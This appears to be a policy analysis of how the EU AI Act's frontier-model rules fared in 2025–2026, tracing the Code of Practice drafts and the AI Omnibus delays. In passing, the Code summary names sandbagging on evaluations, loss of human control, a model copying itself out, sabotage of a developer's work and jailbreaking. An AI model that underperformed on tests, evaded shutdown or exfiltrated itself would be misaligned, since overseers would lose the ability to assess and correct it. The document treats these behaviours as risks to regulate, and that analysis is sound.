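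Regnier gave the Commission's refusal on 4 July, and it covered the bans, the model duties and the high-risk duties. But he was responding to complaints from member states as well as companies, and in the same answer he offered them the service desk, a simplification package due later in the year, and flexibility over the Code's starting date.

Reporters then asked Regnier about an interview that Virkkunen had given to Politico that week. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), she said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on the standards. Regnier did not contradict her. The two officials were firm about the model duties but left open a delay to the high-risk duties, even though Regnier had given both dates together. Agence Europe reflected this ambiguity in its headline,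 writing that the Commission was not opening the door to a "generalised" grace period "at this stage".

Later that month the AI Office did announce a grace period of sorts. Torchio and Goodger report that it gave signatories of the Code one year for models released after 2 August 2025, and promised them more leniency in later proceedings and fines. The Commission gave up little by granting the year, because the Act did not let it fine model providers before August 2026. The leniency could matter more, because it continues after fines become possible. It is hard to tell how much it adds, since Article 101 already requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account.

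### From refusal to proposal

By the end of August the Commission was saying openly that a decision on delay would come "very, very soon", according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'*. He wrote that the possible suspension notably concerned high-risk systems. In September, after Mario Draghi had asked for a pause on high-risk rules, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025), which left room for a partial one.

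In August 2025, days after the EU and the United States settled a joint trade agreement, Trump threatened to retaliate against foreign taxes and rules on technology. A journalist raised the threat at the European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 26/08/2025* (2025).

In early November the Financial Times obtained a draft of the simplification package. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), which reprints the story, describes a one-year grace period for companies that break the high-risk rules and a delay until August 2027 for fines under the transparency rules. The draft also gave more of the enforcement to the AI Office. None of the changes described involves Article 55. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. Reuters said in *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark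 AI act* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the report.

Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) reports that Regnier gave a different motive on 7 November, saying that the Commission was hearing concerns from industry and member states. When a journalist asked about American pressure, he replied that it was not for a third country to decide. Some member states did have concerns. Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* reports that at a summit in Berlin that month, the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, backed postponing the high-risk duties and said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing Europe's ability to innovate. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November.

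### Which statements a frontier developer had reason to heed

| 2025 | Statement | Duties concerned | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Von der Leyen promises to cut red tape | None named | Change of emphasis |
| 14 February | Virkkunen says the Code will not add to the Act's reporting requirements | Model duties | Promise about future rules |
| 9 April | The Commission announces a service desk and a consultation | The whole Act | Change of emphasis |
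| 5 June | Virkkunen does not rule out postponing "some parts" | Not specified | Conditional promise about future law |
| 4 July | Regnier refuses a pause | Bans, model duties and high-risk duties | Commitment on enforcement |
| July | The AI Office promises signatories a grace period and leniency | Model duties | Commitment on enforcement |
| 22 September | Volman rules out an "overall moratorium" | The whole Act | Commitment on enforcement |
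| 19 November | The Commission proposes a postponement | High-risk duties | Promise about future law |

Between 26 May and 4 July, developers had the most reason to doubt that Article 55 would apply on schedule. The press was reporting a possible pause of the whole Act, at least one government wanted the pause to cover the model duties, and Virkkunen had not said which parts might be delayed. A company deciding in June whether to hire evaluators for August could sensibly have waited a few weeks. After 4 July it no longer had that reason to wait, because the Commission was talking only about delaying other parts of the Act.

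In November the Commission proposed to move the high-risk deadline, one of two upcoming deadlines Regnier had named on 4 July, but kept the other, for models. A developer could take this as proof that the Commission treats frontier models differently, or as proof that it will reverse a refusal to delay after about four months. The first interpretation is better supported. In the week of the refusal, Virkkunen told Politico that the high-risk date was conditional on standards, and reports of the interview mention no such condition for the model duties.

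The July promise of leniency and Virkkunen's February remark about reporting directly concerned frontier developers, and neither needed a vote in Parliament. They are easy to overlook beside the argument over the pause.

### Whether American pressure was the cause

The cause of the retreat helps to predict what the EU will do next. If the postponement happened because standards were late, the frontier duties are fairly safe, because developers already have the Code to work from. The duties are less safe if the cause was American pressure, since most of the companies they apply to are American and the US government has already objected to the Code.

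Critics point to the order of events. The Commission dropped the liability proposal on the day Vance spoke in Paris, and Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the two in their headline, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. The American letter went out in April, and news of a possible pause came in May. The August trade agreement came three months before the proposal to postpone. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* concluded that the criticism "may be having an impact", but also reported Virkkunen's denial.

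Virkkunen's denial that she gave way to Washington proves little, because she would have denied it whether or not it was true. The timing also proves little, because American officials criticised EU technology rules so often in 2025 that almost any decision in Brussels would have followed some speech, letter or threat. The withdrawal of the liability proposal also had a cause inside the Commission. *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen herself pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while the commissioner responsible for the proposal was not fully invested in defending it. This does not show what persuaded Virkkunen to seek the withdrawal.

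The EU's retreat fits European pressure better than American pressure. Washington opposed adopting the Code as drafted and, if Bloomberg's source is right, wanted the whole Act suspended. The Commission still published the Code in July and let the duties for AI models begin in August. In November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, after Czechia, Sweden and dozens of European companies had asked for a delay. The standards were also late, for reasons unrelated to Trump. They were due by August 2025, but adamleonsmith noted that spring that the European standards bodies expected to adopt them only in 2026.

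That reasoning has two weak points. The US mission objected to the third draft of the Code, and the text changed before the final version in July, so Washington may have got some of what it wanted. The mission also wrote to several European governments, so a request from a national government was not necessarily independent of Washington. Governments had other reasons to listen. The Irish Times describes fears that Trump would start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. A minister could have wanted the delay to help domestic industry and also been glad to please the Americans.

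Some documents could help show how much American pressure influenced the EU. The text of the April letter would show which passages of the Code the Americans wanted removed, and one could check whether those passages disappeared. Dated drafts of the November proposal, along with records of the talks in which the EU was "engaging" with Washington, would show whether any clause was added after an American request. A change that only the American side had sought would be strong evidence of influence, but one that European companies had wanted for years would provide little evidence either way. The case for American influence would also be much stronger if the Commission treated an American developer more gently than Mistral for the same failing.

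Virkkunen's later statements do not settle the matter. In September 2026 she told Axios (2026) that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before release and discussing it with its G7 partners. That is a step towards closer scrutiny of frontier models, but the US had its own voluntary frameworks by then, so the EU could have taken that step without defying the US.

European demand and late standards are enough to explain why the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. American pressure may well have made the decision easier, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. American influence on the Code is more plausible, because Washington had made a specific complaint and the drafters could respond without changing the law.

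## How the Code of Practice changed between its drafts

If the EU softened its frontier rules in 2025 without changing the law, it most likely did so in the Code of Practice, which can be checked by comparing the published drafts. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, three of which worked on the safety duties, and the chairs produced three drafts before the final text. *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

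The first two drafts came out before the Paris summit, and the third a month after it. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, after the American letter and the argument over a pause. If political pressure in 2025 weakened the Code, the weakening should appear in the third draft and the final text.

### The four versions side by side

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was an outline, with boxes of open questions between its rules. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) filled in some of the gaps, though the chairs warned that they had not yet addressed everything. In the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs sorted the rules into short commitments with more detailed measures beneath them. The final safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose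 AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept that structure.

In the table, a "framework" is a company's written plan for managing systemic risk, and a "report" applies that plan to one model. RAND, an American research institute, grades how well companies protect their model weights from theft, with higher levels meaning protection against stronger attackers.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
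|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | 17 (under the name "measures") | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| List of risks | Six that companies must treat as systemic; others optional | A core list, plus "additional risks for consideration" | A core list, plus other risks "for potential consideration" | Four that companies must always assess, plus a compulsory search for others |
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | A commitment on external risk assessment | Independent assessment before release, unless the model is safe enough without it | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions |
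| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and protections | A commitment on protections | A commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation appears as an example of good practice |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | A commitment on public transparency | Information relevant to public understanding, where necessary | Summaries of the framework and reports, where necessary |
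| Security target | Left open | A commitment on security | At least RAND's level 3, and higher levels as the measures specify | A goal that the company sets, covering at least insiders and attackers without state backing |

The first row makes the cuts look larger than they were. The number of commitments fell by six between March and July, but the final safety chapter has 40 pages, while the whole first draft, including its copyright rules, had 36. Most of the six commitments moved to other parts of the code. Managing risk throughout a model's life became Measure 1.2, reviewing whether the framework is adequate became Measure 1.3, and notifying the AI Office became part of Measures 1.4 and 7.7. Outside evaluation moved to an appendix that signatories must follow. The separate commitments on documentation and public transparency became one. Only the promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers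 stopped being a commitment altogether.

The table omits an earlier loss. In the first two drafts, the chairs planned to attach key performance indicators to the rules, which would have given the AI Office something specific to measure a company against. In March they dropped the indicators, told participants not to expect them in the final version, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final text still included some equally specific requirements, such as deadlines in days for reporting incidents.

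### From the framework to the incident report

Under the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a company that signs the safety chapter must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must include a forecast of when one of the company's models will reach a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones. The company must review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, for example after a serious incident.

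The next step is to identify the risks. Four are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
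- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first draft listed two more systemic risks, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final text treats automated AI research as a possible source of risk and mentions it again under loss of control. Companies must consider large-scale discrimination under the final text but may set it aside.

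To find those further risks, the company works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. A risk from this list counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each risk that does, and for the four compulsory risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

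Then the company tests the model. Its evaluators must be able to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. The company must also estimate how likely and severe each harm is, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

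Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. The company can skip this evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip it if the model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". Any model released before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as that reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This rule is lenient toward old models but does little for a company at the frontier, because a new flagship will normally score higher than its predecessors and so fail the comparison.

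After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. In most cases, it cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. To give an invented example, a company might set its first biological tier at a model that explains published methods clearly, and its second at a model that can guide a beginner through laboratory work they would otherwise fail. If a new model falls just short of the second tier, the company must still leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's ability and users may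 get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further, and must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

So the company judges its own model by criteria it wrote itself, and the AI Office sees its reasons. The European Commission's first draft already let companies set their own conditions for stopping, and it would have let them continue past those conditions by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final text has no such provision, so it is somewhat stricter on this point.

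The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The chapter suggests filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. For security, each company names the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure. The company must then encrypt its models' weights, limit access to them, run background checks and isolate its models so they cannot copy themselves out.

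The European Commission's third draft, from March, sought protection against the same kinds of attackers as the final text, so the minimum level of security hardly changed. The final text dropped the draft's external benchmark and its pledge to achieve higher levels of security. The security goal must still cover "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service has to plan for one, but the company judges which attacks to expect.

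The results go into the model report, in which the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe how it tested the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge for itself. The office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The first draft had asked for the report before the decision to release. Regulators therefore lost the chance to read it in advance, although they could not have blocked a release under the first draft either. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

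The final step is reporting incidents. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
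| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the final text, a company must send an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first draft set no such deadlines, but it did ask companies to report near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The final text does not require companies to report near misses separately, though a near miss can prompt a company to reassess its model, and data on near misses may belong in the report on a later incident.

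The loss of near-miss reporting matters because regulators in other fields learn a good deal from near misses. The change is consistent with Virkkunen's promise in February 2025 that the Code would not add to the Act's reporting requirements, which cover only serious incidents, but nobody has shown that her promise caused it.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The list of risks caused more public argument than any other part of the safety chapter. Torchio and Goodger trace its split into two groups to the second draft, where the chairs put nuclear risks and loss of oversight in the core group and fundamental rights among the "additional" ones. But the first draft, in November 2024, already had a similar division. Companies had to treat six risks as systemic and could choose whether to identify others, such as large-scale privacy violations. So the optional group predates the politics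 of 2025, although the chairs kept it in March and gave it an even weaker-sounding name.

The chairs explained in the third draft that they thought these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). They meant the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This makes some sense, because a hiring tool can discriminate whether it runs on a frontier model or a simple formula, and the high-risk rules cover both kinds.

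In March 2025 eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to object. They included Benifei, Voss and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council under the Spanish presidency. The members of Parliament among them came from four political groups. They said that the legislators had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused how a model is classed as posing systemic risk with which risks its provider must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities may put it in that class, but its provider must then assess every serious risk it poses to health, safety, rights or society. They also argued that a code of practice cannot narrow what the legislators agreed, and they asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did so.

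The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports both sides. It lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, so a Code that made all risks to those rights optional was hard to defend. But the same sentence requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Capability therefore helps determine which risks are systemic, as the drafters believed, and not only which models are in the class.

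The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, argued in reply to the drafters that existing digital laws do not deal with the risks to rights from general-purpose models. It also cited research on a dialect spoken in the United States. In that research, greater scale improved a model's understanding of the dialect but appeared to worsen its bias. A bias that grows with scale could be specific to the most advanced models and so meet the Act's definition.

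The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, made a broader complaint to the AI Office, saying the draft would "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected, for example, that providers had to publish only their contact details. That objection concerns the documentation required for every general-purpose model, while the safety chapter has its own rules on publication. The open letter EDRi published in July 2025 dealt with a different threat, the proposed delay and reopening of the Act.

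The critics got part of what they wanted. The Code no longer includes the optional list, and signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights, describe to the AI Office how they did so, and assess the risks that qualify. They can still drop a risk by concluding that it is not specific to advanced capabilities. The effect of these changes will depend largely on whether the AI Office accepts one-line explanations.

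The drafters' original reason for making the list optional has since weakened. They had relied partly on the Act's rules for AI systems, and legislators have now postponed the most important of these, the high-risk duties. This delay elsewhere in the Act does matter for the frontier rules, because if the list had stayed optional, a frontier developer could have left discrimination to rules that did not yet apply.

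### Industry's access and the last round of drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported on 30 April 2025 that industry had privileged access to the drafting. Torchio and Goodger summarise its finding as workshops reserved for companies and better access to meetings with the Commission. The European Commission's third draft openly lists workshops for providers among the main features of the process, but none for civil society. Everyone else could join the working groups and comment in writing. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

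Access of this kind gives companies more chances to persuade, but it is not evidence that they succeeded. The chairs also needed to learn from developers what was practical, such as how long a thorough evaluation takes. CCIA Europe was still objecting to external evaluations on the day the final Code came out, so the industry had not got what it wanted on that issue despite its access. The report appeared ten weeks before the final text, too early to explain the last edits.

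The last edits are the hardest to trace. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts in the working groups said the Commission was open at first but became much less so around the time of the third draft. The final text left out that draft's commitment on whistleblowers and its named security level. Participants had been able to compare the second and third drafts with the ones before them and object, but they saw these last changes only once the text was final.

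In July, several members of Parliament alleged late cuts to public transparency and risk assessment, but the published chapter has rules on both. If someone cut public transparency from a late version, it was back in a modest form by 10 July. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, whereas the first draft would have had them publish the documents themselves, with redactions. The third draft, from March, already included the condition of necessity, so at least that part of the weakening was not a last-minute change. On risk assessment, the published text is broader than the third draft because it makes the search for further risks compulsory.

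### How large the concessions were

Torchio and Goodger compared the versions in September 2025 and concluded that the drafters had made "significant concessions", particularly in the last few months. They still called the final Code an "acceptable compromise" and a first step. Part of their criticism concerns copyright, where they think the third draft conceded a lot to developers and the final rules cover little beyond web crawling. Copyright is outside the frontier rules, so their overall verdict does not necessarily apply to the safety chapter. Several of their claims about that chapter also do not match its text.

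They write that the final Code removed whistleblower protection. It did remove the commitment, but it kept some of the content in Measure 8.3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, under which companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". Two of the measure's seven examples of such a culture are telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A company can promote a healthy risk culture in other ways, so it makes no firm promise to do either.

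EU law still protects whistleblowers regardless of the Code, because Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The March commitment was broader because it covered information about systemic risks. It would have protected an engineer who reported a model they believed was dangerous, even if the company had followed every rule.

In a statement published on *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), a Future of Life Institute web page that reproduces the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter acknowledged that current legal protections for whistleblowers have limitations. They urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblowing channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights that national channels offer. They also said that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced legal constraints,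 but did not say which provisions they had given up. They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

The chairs removed the optional category of systemic risks, but the final version still treats the four compulsory risks differently from others. A company must assess these four risks without first asking whether they qualify, and it must set capability tiers for each. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Torchio and Goodger are therefore only partly right that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

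Part of the confusion comes from the word "tier". In the debate over the drafts, it meant a ranking of risks by importance, with weapons above discrimination, but in the final Code it means a level of capability within a single risk. Summaries can therefore be correct whether they describe the Code as abolishing tiers or as requiring them.

Signatories still have to check at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, so Torchio and Goodger are wrong to list adequacy assessments among the things that the final text removed. They are also wrong that the chapter lacks any safeguards during a model's development. Companies must run lighter tests throughout development and may continue only if the risks are acceptable, although the AI Office gets the full report only around the time of release.

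The Code of Practice kept its requirement for outside evaluation. This may be the most valuable requirement it kept, because outside evaluation does not depend on a company's opinion of its own model.

For the safety chapter alone, "significant concessions" is somewhat too strong. Between March and July, the drafters removed a firm promise to protect whistleblowers and a named level of security. Compared with the first draft, signatories also publish less, report later and do not have to disclose near misses. But they now have fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, detailed standards for testing and a wider set of risks to consider. The losses in the last round came after the US mission objected to the March draft and while companies were pressing for lighter requirements, which fits the theory that American and industry pressure had an effect. But a simple retreat under pressure would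 not explain why the chairs moved towards the members of Parliament on fundamental rights in the same months.

### Who signed

The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Signatories also get the leniency that the AI Office promised in July 2025.

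The number 21 is little guide to frontier safety, because the safety chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The drafters wanted that group to stay small. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to act, for instance by raising the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification. CCIA Europe also wanted a higher threshold. Because the drafters themselves suggested raising it, doing so would not in itself be evidence of a retreat. That would depend on whether the new threshold still covered every model at the frontier.

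xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For the frontier rules, its partial signature counts as much as a full one, and it suggests that the safety commitments were not what kept xAI from signing the rest.

Meta first rejected the Code in February 2025, when the chairs had published only two drafts. It still did not sign after they made further changes, which included weakening the promises on whistleblowers and security.

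## What the AI Omnibus postponed and what it left alone

The chairs could revise the Code without a vote in Parliament, but changing the Act took new legislation. The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 contained 33 numbered amendments to the Act. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026 contains 43. The legislators worked fast. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs five days later, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

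### From the proposal to the law

| Provision | Original Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
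| Registration of listed systems that the provider considers exempt | Required | Abolished | Required, with less detail |
| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under the AI Act | Under the EU's machinery law |
| Simpler technical paperwork | Small and medium-sized companies | Also somewhat larger companies | Also somewhat larger companies |
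| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | None | From 2 December 2026 |
| Applications that a company builds on its own model | The AI Office has a supervisory role | The AI Office alone supervises most of them | The same, with more exceptions and detailed powers |

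The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards and other support for companies were ready. If it had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that there was enough support, the duties for hiring tools would have begun on 1 April 2027. The legislators removed this mechanism and kept only the proposal's latest start dates. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, but the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready sooner.

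The delay will also let some systems avoid the high-risk duties permanently. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cut-off moves with the start date, so for listed uses it is now 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to recital 39, a provider that sells a single unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely.

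The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register a listed system in the EU's public database if they claim an exemption for it. The legislators kept the requirement, so outsiders can still find out who has claimed an exemption, but providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons.

The legislators also shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. That period ended on 2 December 2026, the day the bans they had added began, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. The bans cover apps made for "undressing" people in photographs, and any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A frontier developer's general-purpose image generator could meet the second description. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes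 Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for breaking Article 55.

For AI in products, the legislators made three cuts that were not in the Commission's proposed amendments, which the Commission had called technical. First, they moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so machine makers may end up with much the same duties. Second, the legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. Third, they told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, which high-risk requirements it can lift for other products because existing product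 laws already protect people equally well.

The relief for smaller companies changed less. The Commission proposed extending several concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business, and the legislators agreed. These companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. The legislators made one exception, keeping the higher maximum for those that break one of the Act's bans.

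### What the law says about frontier models

None of the 43 amendments changes Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties of model providers. The amendments follow the order of the Act. Amendment 20 deals with Article 50, and amendment 21 begins "in Article 56, paragraph 6 is replaced by the following". The list also goes from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving out the Commission's powers over those providers in Articles 88 to 94, and from Article 99 to Article 111, leaving out the fines in Article 101.

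The start date for the rules on general-purpose AI models did not move either. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison of the old and proposed wording by the law firm William Fry, quotes the original Article 113. Point (b) lists Chapter V, which contains those rules, among the parts that "shall apply from 2 August 2025". The legislators replaced points (a) and (c) and added a point (d), but left point (b) unchanged. In recital 31 they also restated that the "Commission has exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models under Article 88".

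Amendment 37 of the Omnibus mentions Article 51 but does not alter the Commission's power to change the threshold of 10^25 operations. The amendment restates the full list of the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, including this one, because the legislators were adding two unrelated powers to the list.

The only change to the chapter on models is in Article 56, which covers codes of practice. The legislators removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. They also let the Commission decide alone whether a code is adequate, a judgment it used to make together with the AI Board, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This does not affect the current Code, which both have already approved, but a weaker code in future would need only the Commission's approval.

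The Omnibus does affect frontier developers in other roles, mostly by adding to their obligations. Besides adding the new bans, legislators rewrote Article 25, which covers companies that supply parts for high-risk systems, to name AI models among those parts. A developer whose model goes into another company's high-risk tool must agree in writing what information and technical access the toolmaker will get, and can be fined if it does not. Because Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, this will apply to listed uses only from December 2027. The new Article 4a also allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain kinds of bias in a model.

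The largest change for frontier developers is in supervision. Many of them sell applications built on their own models, including chatbots and coding assistants, and the AI Office is now the only authority that supervises most of these. The Commission had proposed to define the office's powers later, in an implementing act, but the legislators wrote them into Articles 75a to 75d of the Act. The office can order a company to explain how a system works. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms while it does so. It can accept binding commitments, impose fines and add daily penalties until the company complies. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

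The Commission has no comparable right to enter premises when it investigates a model under Articles 91 to 93. Evidence from inspecting an application might help fill that gap, because Article 75a allows the office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and Article 55 is part of the same regulation. On that wording, documents that inspectors find while checking a chatbot could support a case about the model it runs on, although a company would probably contest this in court.

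### One company before and after the amendment

A hypothetical company trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and releases it in the EU on 1 October 2026. On the same day, it starts selling private employers a CV-screening tool built on that model.

| Duty | Start under the original Act | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about the model (Article 52) | Within two weeks of learning that training will pass the threshold | No change |
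| Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content (Article 53) | 1 October 2026 | No change |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Article 55) | 1 October 2026 | No change |
| Manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight (Articles 9 to 15) | 1 October 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and only once the tool's design changes significantly |
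| Employers oversee the tool and tell applicants about it (Article 26) | 1 October 2026 | The same as for the tool's provider |

The duties for the model start on the day of release under either version of the Act, and the Commission can already fine the company for neglecting them. The Omnibus changed only when the duties for the tool apply. Under the original Act, the company would have had to meet them from the first sale, because the tool went on the market after the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. The launch now falls before the new cut-off, so the duties will not apply even in December 2027 if the company does not change the design. A competitor that launches an identical tool two days after the new cut-off will have to meet all of them immediately.

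The exemption may not last long. AI companies replace their models often, and moving the tool to a newer model could well count as a significant change in its design, though the legislators did not say whether it does. The Omnibus did not suspend the GDPR or the laws against discrimination in hiring, so the company still has to obey them.

The tool's main supervisor also changed from a national authority, under the original Act, to the AI Office, which also supervises the model. If a separate company had built the same tool on the same model, a national authority would still supervise it.

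### Whether the delay matters for frontier safety

One argument that the delay matters little for frontier safety is that the high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is not a hiring tool or a medical device, so the duties would not have applied to it even if they had begun on time. They also would not have stopped a thief from copying a model's weights, or a model from sabotaging its developer's work. These dangers depend on what the model can do and how well its developer guards it, which Article 55 already covers. On this view, the people who lose from the delay are job applicants, borrowers and asylum seekers, and their loss is serious.

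The opposing argument is that developers cannot foresee everything that happens once other companies deploy a model. Recital 37 supports this. In it, the legislators list bias, "unpredictable model behaviour" and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. These are weaknesses of models, including frontier models.

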